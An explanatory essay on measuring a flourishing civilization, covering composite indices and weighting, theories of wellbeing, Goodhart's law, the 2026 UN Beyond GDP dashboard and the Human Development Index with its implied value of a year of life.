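# Indicators and measures for recognizing a flourishing civilization

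## What a measure of a flourishing civilization has to do

A civilization flourishes when its people's lives go well and its shared affairs are in good order. Governments, international bodies and researchers have spent decades trying to measure this. They add up economic output, count years of schooling and infant deaths, ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and pay specialists to grade elections and prisons. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission, cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 indices combining several such figures. Nobody can observe flourishing directly, so all these measures rely on signs of it, and most disputes in the field are about how far to trust those signs.

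British health care provides examples of most of the basic terms. An *indicator* is a single observed quantity that people use as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines the share of calls about life-threatening emergencies that ambulance crews reach within 8 minutes, which is used as a sign of good emergency care. A *dashboard* is a set of indicators reported side by side without being combined. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the time that patients spend in emergency departments in England became one of several figures on a quality dashboard in 2011. A *composite index* is one number made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The star ratings that English hospitals received from 2001 to 2005 were a rough version,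 ranging from zero to three stars based on a few key targets and a longer scorecard.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. Wordy questions lower the construct validity of a mathematics exam, because slow readers lose marks however well they calculate.

### From an idea to a number

Anyone who measures flourishing has to use judgement to define it, choose indicators for it, and turn those indicators into a score.

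A measure of flourishing needs a definition, and the word has many meanings. One office may define it as a long, healthy and educated life. Another may add political freedom or the state of rivers and forests, and a religious order would want piety. Any definition leaves something out. It helps to separate objections to the definition from objections to the measurement. A critic may accept the definition but think the life-expectancy figures rest on a bad census. Better data could answer that objection, but not the objection that the definition omits friendship.

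A definition of well-being is easier to defend when it applies only to a specific group. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova gives the example of refugee children travelling alone through Europe. The children are too different to compare as whole people, but they generally all need safety, sustenance and care, and an observer can measure the lack of these. A definition that has to fit every member of a civilization cannot rely on such a simple list of needs.

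The next step is to choose the indicators. The OECD handbook advises builders to decide what they would like to measure before looking at what data exist, but it acknowledges that scarce data often force a substitute, such as the number of employees who have access to a computer in place of the number who use one. Filling gaps in the data takes more judgement. If rich households decline to report their income and a statistician fills the blanks with the average of everyone else, the country will look poorer than it is, and no statistical test will reveal the mistake.

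The last step is arithmetic, and it has the most choices in it. Years of schooling and patents per head come in different units, so the builder first puts them on a common scale. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes the usual method, in which a country's score is

100 × (its value − the lowest value) / (the highest value − the lowest value).

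Then the builder weights the scores and combines them. The OECD handbook works through an example, the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001. Finland and Japan scored as follows on its eight indicators.

| Indicator | Finland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 19 | 100 |
| Royalties and licence fees from abroad | 46 | 24 |
| Internet | 86 | 21 |
| Technology exports | 63 | 100 |
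| Telephones | 100 | 100 |
| Electricity | 100 | 100 |
| Years of schooling | 82 | 78 |
| University students in science and engineering | 100 | 36 |

A simple average puts Finland ahead, 74 to 70. Counting patents twice, on the view that invention matters most, puts Japan ahead, 73 to 68. A geometric mean, which multiplies the eight scores and takes the eighth root, penalizes very low scores more heavily and puts Finland ahead by a wider margin, 67 to 59. The underlying scores are the same each time, so the ranking depends on how they are combined. The handbook states that weights "are essentially value judgements". This includes equal weights, which treat a point on any indicator as worth a point on any other. Even gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, is a weighted sum. Its weights are market prices, so it largely leaves out goods that nobody sells.

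Some statisticians would therefore publish only a dashboard of separate indicators. The OECD handbook quotes a description of two camps, in which aggregators think a single summary figure captures something real and gets the attention of the press and ministers, while non-aggregators find the weights arbitrary. The non-aggregators have a point, but a minister who reads twenty figures on a dashboard and acts on three has also weighted them, without recording how. It is more useful to recompute the index under many defensible choices and publish the range of ranks each country gets. The handbook recommends this, and noted in 2008 that very few studies discussed such uncertainty.

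### Checking a measure against its name

Psychologists have the most developed routine for testing construct validity, because they have long had to infer intelligence or mood from questionnaires. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) sets out the logic. A measure passes if it rests on a plausible theory of what it is meant to measure, if people's answers correlate with one another as they would if the questions measured that thing, and if the scores correlate with other facts roughly as background knowledge would predict. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire, passed in 1985. A single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores also correlated at 0.43 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) with ratings from a long interview about how active they were and how inclined to keep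 learning.

Alexandrova and Haybron accept this logic but criticize how researchers apply it. In research on wellbeing, nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else, so two different questionnaires can both pass. People's overall judgements of their lives follow material prosperity more closely, while their reports of recent feelings follow other things, such as having friends to count on and having been treated with respect the day before. More correlations will not show which is the better measure of wellbeing, because the answer depends on how much money and friendship ought to count. Their other example is a popular mood questionnaire whose designers used statistics to shorten a long list of English mood words. This process kept "attentive" and "alert" but removed joy, tranquillity and anxiety. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to ask also whether a measure reflects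 what is important about its subject, which for wellbeing requires some view of what makes a life go well.

### Three accounts of a good life

In philosophy, *wellbeing* means what is good for a person in itself, unlike wealth, for example, which is good only for what it brings (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). Since Derek Parfit's work of 1984, most philosophers have sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes this sorting. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

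An example that John Rawls made famous, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, illustrates the difference. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all else to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Suppose she could instead prove theorems among colleagues and friends, and that counting grass would bore her but proving theorems would not. Desire theory favors the grass-counting life because it is the one she wants. An objective list that includes knowledge and friendship favors the mathematical life. Hedonism does too, but only because counting would bore her. If counting filled her with bliss, hedonism would favor the grass-counting life, while the objective list would still favor the mathematical one.

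Each account lends itself to different measures. A hedonist would ask people how they feel. Economists turned to desires partly because feelings are hard to measure and compare, whereas preferences can be inferred from choices and measured in money. A list theorist can look directly at schooling, health and friendship. Applied to the mathematician, these measures would give conflicting results even if each worked correctly.

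All three theories face longstanding objections. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they most value, for life and without their knowing it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, yet users would report nothing wrong in a survey of their feelings. Desire theories have to account for an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of what either life would be like. Critics call objective lists elitist because somebody has to decide what is good for people who do not want it. None of these objections is decisive, and the Stanford entry criticizes philosophers who dismiss hedonism after only a brief discussion of the experience machine.

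### Living well, lasting, and noticing

Even an account of wellbeing that everyone agreed on would cover only how well people live now. Someone asking whether a civilization is flourishing may also want to know whether its way of life can last and whether the society would notice its own mistakes.

A society can do well on one measure and badly on another. A fishing town in a record year may have high incomes and contented residents. But if the boats are taking the breeding stock, the catch that lifts this year's figures will leave no fish to catch in ten years, and only a count of the fish would show it. Whether the town would notice depends on whether anybody counts the fish, whether that person can publish a bad result, and whether the council has to listen. An index that averages income with fish stocks would let a rise in one offset a fall in the other. The OECD handbook describes ranking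 methods that do not allow this, for analysts who reject the trade-off.

People can also miss a decline because their own efforts have spoiled the measure. Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people pursue it or stand to gain by it. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relationship to it. After the relationship broke down, the economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities,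 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In 1989, New York State began to publish death rates after heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. By 1992, its risk-adjusted rate was the lowest in the United States. But publication also gives surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients, according to research that Bevan and Hamblin cite, and readers cannot tell from the published rate alone how much of the fall came from better surgery. Public pressure can also improve performance. All the countries of the United Kingdom set the 8-minute ambulance target, but only England counted it towards a public ranking, and only English services reported times that met it.

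In the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing a measure ever higher becomes useless for the true goal, and in the strong form it harms the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. If they are rare enough, a very high score still reflects real achievement. If the discrepancy has a long tail, so that huge gaps turn up fairly often, the highest scores tend to be the ones with the most error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and finds that this does not change the nature of the effect when neither has a long tail. By this reasoning, an indicator of flourishing is safest when people can raise it very far only by making lives better.

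### Judging a world from inside

Goodhart's law describes how a reading can stop matching a sound standard. The standard may also be wrong, which is harder to detect. People judge their world with instruments and standards which that world produced. The inside-observer question is whether they could tell, using only these, that their world was going badly.

The society being measured usually supplies the instruments: its government pays the statisticians, its universities train the experts, and its citizens answer the surveys by comparing their lives with the lives they know. The young monk could honestly report that he was very satisfied. The society can also limit the standards people use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes Thomas Nagel's argument that people under feudalism could not have grasped the reasons for political liberalism, however well they reasoned,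 because they lacked the modern ideas of the individual and the state on which those reasons depend. A feudal statistician with perfect data might have reported on harvests, loyalty and attendance at mass, and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Modern observers are not obviously better placed to judge. Dale Jamieson proposes that any plausible index of moral progress must count the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty, and respect for animals and nature, but he concedes that this list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. Jesse Prinz goes further, arguing that people judge a change in values by the values they now hold, so a society will see the change as an improvement whichever way it went. Michael Huemer replies that torture, slavery, conquest and capital punishment have all declined in recent centuries, and that the best explanation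 for such a coherent shift is that liberal values are true. But the people who single out those trends for explanation mostly hold liberal values already, so his argument will do little to reassure anyone who doubts the observer's judgment.

Other philosophers look for a way to find mistakes without a complete picture of the good society. Philip Kitcher starts with situations that some person or group resents, and asks what solution everyone affected would endorse if they had full information and sympathy for one another. Elizabeth Anderson doubts that discussion is enough. She argues that people with unaccountable power tend not to see the wrong they do, and that better arguments rarely change this. In the campaigns against British slavery and for civil rights in America, she argues, it took organized protest to make people reconsider. Both approaches depend on someone objecting, and the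 monk does not object because he knows of nothing better.

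## The United Nations dashboard for progress beyond GDP

Governments have used gross domestic product (GDP) to measure economic activity since the 1930s, and many people have come to treat it as a measure of how well a country is doing. It suits the first purpose much better. Because GDP adds up production at market prices, a country can raise it by felling a forest or overfishing a sea. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the United Nations General Assembly, told member states in May 2026 that road accidents and chemical disasters can raise it too, according to a United Nations transcript. A parent who looks after a child at home adds nothing to GDP, while a nursery that does the same work adds its fees. The total is also the same whether new income goes to billionaires or to people who cannot afford food.

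In 1934 Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", as the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* recounts. Later economists tried to improve the measure. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari list several attempts, including Daly and Cobb's Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare, which accounted for how a country distributes its income and how fast it depletes its natural resources.

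The main forerunner of the UN's current work is a 2009 report by a commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The commission wanted statisticians to focus less on production and more on people's well-being, and to ask whether that well-being could last. It also saw problems with the alternatives to GDP. In passages that the economist Marc Fleurbaey quotes in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), it said that large dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure, and that the builders of composite indices seldom justify the value judgements in their weights. It recommended that statistical offices supply the data for several different indices. A UN expert group ran into the same problems seventeen years later.

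### Thirty-one indicators

In the Pact for the Future, agreed in September 2024, UN member states asked for a short list of indicators that would complement GDP, apply everywhere and belong to the countries using them. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 14 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs and Stiglitz among the members. A year later the group published *Counting What Counts* (2026), which contains a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 and already report on.

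The table sorts the indicators by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Component | Counts, tests and estimates | People's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, respect for the planet) | Conflict deaths; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity intactness | Discrimination or harassment; violence by a partner |
| Current well-being | Household disposable income; labour underutilization; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; basic reading and mathematics; computer skills; homicides; fine particles in city air; safe drinking water | Time spent on unpaid care and housework; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services |
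| Equity and inclusion | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality; poverty rate; women's hourly pay relative to men's; rural access to an all-season road; overlapping deprivations | None |
| Sustainability and resilience | Produced capital; young people not in work or education; years of life lost to early death; environmental assets | Trust in other people; confidence in the civil service |

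Many of the dashboard's official counts are old or missing. Only a third of countries in conflict produce figures for conflict deaths. The biodiversity series stops in 2014, and in early 2026 the newest figures for city air were from 2019. By contrast, the polling company Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries every year about loneliness and satisfaction with life, though answers about life satisfaction may not mean the same thing everywhere. Other survey data are much patchier. Only 18% of countries can report how satisfied people were with their last use of a public service.

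The group wants national surveys to reduce reliance on private data. Countries would then control their own figures, but a government agency would also be responsible for asking citizens whether they trust the government.

The group chose indicators of outcomes and left out what it calls enablers, such as effective governance. As a result, none of the 31 indicators covers elections, courts or the press. The two indicators of institutions are satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service. A government that jailed its critics could score well on both if it ran efficient clinics, or if people were afraid to complain to an interviewer.

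The experts acknowledge part of this gap. They write that torture, forced disappearances, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and that their indicators give only a partial view of peace and rights. They therefore want qualitative monitoring, legal commitments and institutional safeguards alongside the numbers. They don't argue the point at length, but there are good reasons for it. A state that makes people disappear will rarely keep an honest count of them. A rate per 100,000 also suggests that some level is normal, and that a country can make up for a few cases of torture by improving something else.

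### Why the group could not agree on a headline number

The dashboard does not show whether a country is better off overall if, for example, life expectancy rises while loneliness gets worse. Lustig made this point when she presented the report, and she hopes for a single measure to accompany GDP in the long run. The High-Level Expert Group says it deliberated extensively, but it did not reach consensus on one. Any such measure requires deciding how much health is worth in income and how much inequality a society should tolerate, and there is no generally accepted way to make these decisions.

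Fleurbaey, who advised the group, thinks a dashboard and a single index should be used together. Acting on a dashboard already means weighting its indicators, and an index without a dashboard is not much use, because when the index falls everybody wants to know why. He would start from a theory of what makes a society good, derive the index from it, and then break the index down into a dashboard.

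People hold different theories, and each implies a different index. A utilitarian might average everyone's life satisfaction. An egalitarian would look at the living conditions of the worst off. A meritocrat would compare people born into different circumstances and disregard gaps between those who started from the same place. A libertarian could divide each person's income after tax by their income before it, which would make a rich person who pays heavy taxes count as worse off than a poor person who receives benefits. Fleurbaey concludes that each reasonable school deserves its own index. This is fairer than pretending to agree, but it produces four headline numbers instead of one.

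Others have already proposed candidates. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Multidimensional Living Standards Index and a headline measure of "gross national sustainable development". Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) prefer a small set of measures that count people's deprivations and achievements.

### Where weights come from

The experts divide weighting methods into two groups. Data-driven methods derive weights from statistical patterns. Normative methods set weights on ethical or conceptual grounds, and three are common: weighting everything equally, as the Human Development Index does; asking experts, officials or the public to deliberate; and inferring weights from what people value.

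An invented example applies each method to the same two countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, Northland scores 90 for income, 60 for health and 40 for clean air. Southland scores 55, 75 and 70.

| Method | Weights for income, health and air | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | 40%, 40%, 20% | 68 | 66 |
| Equal | One third each | 63 | 67 |
| Expert panel | 20%, 40%, 40% | 58 | 69 |
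| Preference-based | 60%, 20%, 20% | 74 | 62 |

Northland and Southland each come first twice. The technique in the first row gives more weight to indicators that rise and fall together across countries. Income and health do so here and air does not, so air gets less weight. That weight is based on correlations and doesn't reflect how much clean air matters to people's health. The experts object that such methods still involve value judgements, but nobody states them.

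They call equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Expert panels make their priorities explicit, but the weights they choose depend on who is on the panel and how the organizers phrase the question. For example, a panel of lung specialists would probably choose weights that favor Southland.

Basing weights on people's preferences is arguably the most respectful approach to the people being measured. Researchers can ask people what trade-offs they would make, observe their choices, or estimate how strongly income, health and air quality each predict life satisfaction and use those estimates as weights. But preferences are difficult to elicit, and they may reflect how little else people have known.

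### Two indices in units of income

The High-Level Expert Group described two possible headline indices. The first starts from household disposable income per person and adjusts it for inequality. A country's score is above its average income if the country is more equal than the global median in a base year, and below it if the country is less equal. The data already exist for many countries.

How large the adjustment should be depends on how much a society dislikes inequality. Fleurbaey gives a standard formula for a society of n people, in which uᵢ is the well-being of person i and ρ is the degree of aversion to inequality:

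W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

Suppose a country has two people, with incomes of 10,000 and 40,000. If ρ is 0, inequality does not matter and W is the plain average, 25,000. If ρ is 2, W falls to 16,000, so a society with this degree of aversion to inequality would consider incomes of 16,000 each just as good. A second country, where both people have 18,000, ranks below the first when ρ is 0 and above it when ρ is 2. Income data cannot show which value of ρ is right.

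The second index is the work of Benoît Decerf, Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Lustig, in a 2026 paper that was unpublished when the group cited it. It builds on the first by cutting the score further when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or some other dimension. The underlying idea is *equivalent income*: the income that, combined with good health and other good conditions, would leave someone as well off as they are now. In a simple version with only one other dimension,

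equivalent income = income × e^(b × (life expectancy − benchmark)).

Suppose income is 20,000 and life expectancy is 60, ten years below the benchmark of 70. If people's choices imply that each lost year is as bad as losing about 4% of income, then b is 0.04 and equivalent income is about 13,400.

Equivalent income has advantages over averaging rescaled scores. The result is expressed in money, which people understand, and the analyst needs only the value of each dimension relative to income. Blanchet and Fleurbaey also find that it fits well with existing national accounts. But someone has to choose the benchmarks, and although researchers have estimated what people would give up for a longer life, nobody has yet derived comparable weights for some of the other dimensions. A high income can also outweigh the penalties. A country with an income of 60,000 and a 20% penalty for polluted air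 scores 48,000, well above a country with clean air and an income of 30,000.

### Sustainability as a stock of capital

GDP measures a flow, which is what a country produces in a year. The High-Level Expert Group judges whether well-being can last by looking at the stocks that future well-being depends on. Produced capital includes roads and machines, human capital means health and skills, and natural capital means land, water, soil and ecosystems. Social and institutional capital cover trust among people and confidence in public bodies. In the fishing town described earlier, a record catch would raise GDP, but good capital accounts would show the fish stock shrinking.

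The World Bank and the UN Environment Programme go further and publish measures of total wealth, which price assets as different as fish and harbours so that they can be added together. If a town loses 3 million dollars' worth of fish and builds a harbour worth 4 million, its measured wealth rises by 1 million and it appears more sustainable. The experts call this a "sustainability mirage", because building harbours cannot restore a collapsed fishery and some environmental damage is irreversible. The experts therefore want the capital accounts to be accompanied by indicators tied to planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which humanity can live safely. The dashboard's indicators of this kind currently cover greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity.

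The argument is sound, but it also counts against their second headline index, which lets income offset bad environmental scores in much the same way. The mirage is a reason to keep at least a few environmental limits out of every total.

The capital indicators are at an early stage. Only about 44% of countries have data on environmental assets. Several of the other indicators are proxies. For example, the share of young people who are not in work, education or training stands in for human capital. Even perfect accounts would not show how much capital future generations will need. Blanchet and Fleurbaey conclude that an overall measure of sustainability is impossible without projection models that go far beyond current statistics. The experts also write that each stock will have to be compared with the level required to sustain well-being.

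### Objections and negotiations

Bizikova and Adhikari, two researchers on sustainable development, reviewed 13 published reactions to the report. Nearly everyone agreed that GDP was not enough. Some reviewers thought that 31 indicators were too many to guide a government and that policymakers would keep using GDP unless they had an equally simple alternative. A United Nations University commentary contains a similar warning about scattered indicators that fail to steer decisions. Others replied that reducing well-being to one figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP. Some found the treatment of biodiversity and the global commons inadequate, and many doubted that poor countries had the statistical capacity to fill in the dashboard. Supporters answer that countries can start with the data they already have, because so much of the dashboard comes from the Sustainable Development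 Goals.

Bizikova and Adhikari are most doubtful about the indicators of human rights, peace and social cohesion, because the group gives little guidance on making them reliable and comparable.

According to the United Nations transcript of the first consultation in May 2026, Pakistan's delegate objected that conflict deaths were a narrow measure of peace, and that discrimination and violence against women did not cover the full range of human rights. Russia's delegate objected to subjective indicators, and China's wanted to prioritize objective ones, with data from the UN and official government sources. Relying on official sources would make the figures more uniform but remove some of the few indicators that a government does not produce itself.

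Much of the argument was about whether the new measures should influence who receives cheap development loans. A group of middle-income countries wanted them to, because their average incomes can hide poverty and vulnerability. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not want that to be the main purpose, and pointed to existing indices that help with such decisions. Pakistan's delegate asked how anyone would weigh the indicators if funding came to depend on them, which is a fair question given Goodhart's law. The experts ask universities and civil society groups to publish their own analyses in areas where governments may have a conflict of interest.

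Bizikova and colleagues had expected the General Assembly to act on the recommendations in September 2026. Instead, the diplomats running the UN process circulated a paper that month based on more than 160 submissions. According to the United Nations (2026), contributors still disagreed about whether to have no headline number, a few or a single index. The process resumed on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap that begins with consultations and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

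The experts asked governments to set up national dashboards by 2027, and countries can begin without waiting for a resolution. By July 2026, Mexico had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

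## The Human Development Index and the capabilities approach

The United Nations has had a headline number, the Human Development Index (HDI), since 1990, although the experts on the UN dashboard could not agree on one. The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and income into a score for each country, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) updates it in its Human Development Reports. It is based on the *capabilities approach* of Amartya Sen, who argued that a society does well to the extent that its people are free to lead lives they have reason to value.

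### Why neither income nor satisfaction is enough

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) asked what a society that cares about equality should try to equalize. He considered a disabled person with an ordinary income and a cheerful temperament. An official who looks only at income will give this person no extra help, although someone who needs a wheelchair has to spend more than others to get around. An official who looks at satisfaction will not help either, because the person is already happy. Sen thought the person's claim to help came from what they were unable to do.

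The first half of the argument is about *conversion*, the rate at which people turn goods into ways of living. It varies with their bodies, the climate and the customs around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith's observation that an English labourer in Smith's day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, which the Greeks and Romans had done without. Appearing in public without shame therefore cost more in the richer society. Conversion also depends on public services. An essay from Ethical Politics points out that someone who spends money on protection from crime and disease is worse off than someone on the same income who lives where neither is a threat.

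The second half concerns *adaptive preferences*, wants and standards that have adjusted to what a person is able to get. In 2002, Sen gave the example of two Indian states. Kerala had the longest life expectancy in the country and also the highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, with shorter lives and much worse clinics, had one of the lowest rates. Kerala's people had more schooling and saw doctors more often, so they recognized as illness what people in Bihar took to be normal. A survey of how healthy people felt would therefore have wrongly ranked Bihar above Kerala. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, used death records to calculate an average lifespan that gives extra weight to early deaths, and got 69 years for rural Kerala and 55 for rural Bihar in 2011–15.

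Adaptation is much harder to identify in a particular person. A woman who tells an interviewer that she accepts her husband's control of the money may be content, resigned, or afraid that he will hear her answer. Some adaptation is also sensible, as when an old man stops minding that he can no longer run. If researchers discount every contented answer from a poor person, they cannot learn from those answers that their own standards are wrong.

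### Functionings, capabilities and the question of a list

In Sen's alternative, a *functioning* is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished. A *capability* is the person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not they choose it. Ethical Politics illustrates the difference with Gandhi, who chose to fast. Gandhi on a fast and a labourer in a famine may be equally undernourished, so a record of their functionings would not distinguish them, even though only Gandhi could have eaten.

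Capabilities appeal to people who worry about imposing one way of life on everybody, because a government can secure people's freedoms and let them choose how to use them. Capabilities are also hard to measure. Surveyors can record a person's weight, but they cannot directly observe the options that person had and didn't take, such as a meal they could have eaten.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that every government should secure for each citizen up to a threshold: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; planning one's own life; belonging and self-respect; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. Because each is a separate entitlement, a government cannot make up for denying one by supplying more of another.

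Sen declined to give such a list. He thought the right selection of capabilities depends on its purpose, since a study of famine needs different ones from a study of universities. He also thought a society should settle its priorities by public discussion instead of taking them from a theorist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible, multi-purpose framework rather than a precise theory of wellbeing. Ingrid Robeyns takes a similar view in *Capabilitarianism*, a critique of Nussbaum's description of the approach.

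Each position creates a problem for measurement. Measurement requires a list, so anyone who follows Sen has to make the selection that he would not make. If people choose the list through discussion, those who have adapted to their situation may leave out what they most lack. The young monk described earlier would not have asked for a choice of occupation. Nussbaum's list would include it, but using her list means relying on her judgement.

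### How UNDP calculates the index

Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched the Human Development Reports, wanted a single figure because he thought only a number as crude as GDP could compete with it. Sen was sceptical at first but changed his mind and helped design the index.

The calculation begins with four indicators. Life expectancy represents health. Education has two indicators: expected schooling, the years of school a child starting now can expect to receive, and mean schooling, the average years completed by adults aged 25 and over. National income per person, adjusted for price differences, represents the standard of living. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set minimum and maximum values, called goalposts, for each indicator and use them to rescale a country's value to a score between 0 and 1. A country with a life expectancy of 75, expected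 schooling of 14 years, mean schooling of 10 years and an income of $20,000 would score as follows.

| Indicator | Value | Minimum | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 75 | 20 | 85 | 0.846 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 14 | 0 | 18 | 0.778 |
| Mean schooling (years) | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0.667 |
| Income per person | $20,000 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.800 |

The minimums are meant to be levels at which a society can just survive. No country had a life expectancy below 20 in the twentieth century, and societies have existed without schools. The income minimum is very low because official figures miss much of what subsistence farmers produce for themselves. The maximum of 18 years of schooling is roughly equivalent to a master's degree. The maximum life expectancy of 85 years was chosen as a realistic aspiration, although Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino have already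 passed it.

Income enters as a logarithm, on the reasoning that each extra dollar expands people's capabilities less than the one before:

income score = [ln(20,000) − ln(100)] / [ln(75,000) − ln(100)] = 0.800.

Without logarithms, the same income would score only 0.27. The next step averages the two education scores, giving 0.722. The last step takes the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

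HDI = (0.846 × 0.722 × 0.800)^(1/3) = 0.788.

This puts the country in UNDP's "high" category, just below the "very high" threshold of 0.800. Benin, which UNDP uses as its example, scored 0.515 in 2023. If the imaginary country doubled its income to $40,000, its score would rise to 0.821. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score, and nine countries had passed that limit by 2023.

The index is most useful for comparing countries with similar incomes but different levels of health and schooling. It can also identify countries that score low for their income. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Equatorial Guinea had an income of nearly $14,000 per person in 2019 but almost the same HDI as Zambia, where income was about $3,300. Equatorial Guinea's oil money had evidently not bought its people the health and schooling it could have. Kuwait had more than twice Croatia's income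 but ranked 21 places lower on the HDI.

The finer rankings are less reliable. Ghislandi and colleagues cite a study that found errors in the data large enough to put 34% of countries in the wrong category. They also object that the components overlap, since educated people tend to be richer and live longer. Their own measure uses only ages at death, so schooling and income count only when they lengthen lives. It correlates at 0.93 with the HDI, but Norway, long at the top of the HDI, comes ninth. Their proposal would make the data more reliable, but it would give no value to education that doesn't lengthen life, which is hard to reconcile with the views of Sen or Nussbaum.

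### The implied price of a year of life

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the HDI as a simple average of its three dimension scores. It changed to the geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension could no longer fully compensate for a low score in another. This also changed how much extra income is needed to offset a lower life expectancy in the index.

Any formula that combines the two implies a price for a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. In the worked example, income would have to rise by about $2,060. In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, an extra $61 would be enough. In one with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 83, it would take about $6,500. For small changes, the price as a share of income is

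ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20).

As income approaches the minimum of $100, the logarithm approaches zero and so does the price.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, calculated these prices for the 2010 version. He found that a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would have increased the country's HDI. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found the opposite problem with schooling, because the index valued an extra year of it at many times its economic return.

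Zimbabwe's figure was so extreme because its income was very close to the minimum, which was $163 at the time, according to a summary by The English School. UNDP has since lowered the minimum to $100, and the implied values of a year of life have become less extreme. Using the 2016 formula, Ghislandi and colleagues found that a year of life was worth 6.2% of income in Haiti and 9.3% in Austria. Under the simple average, it had been worth about 10% everywhere. The present index still values longevity less in poor countries, even relative to their incomes.

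Francisco Rodríguez, who led research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, not everything a society values, so nobody should interpret its trade-offs as the value of a life. In his view, the high prices in rich countries mean only that extra income does little to expand capabilities there. He also considered the practical effect small, since sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

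Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that a trade-off is the ratio of two weights, and that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs. He is right about this. In its answers to common questions, UNDP justifies equal weights by assuming that all human beings value the three dimensions equally, which is a claim about values. Rodríguez's distinction also would not help a minister in a poor country who used the index to choose between a road and a clinic.

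A philosophical disagreement underlies the dispute. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere's *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* describes two conflicting intuitions: that an extra year of life has the same value for everyone, and that its value depends on what the person can do with it. The second could justify a somewhat lower value for a year lived in severe poverty, but hardly one as low as 51 cents.

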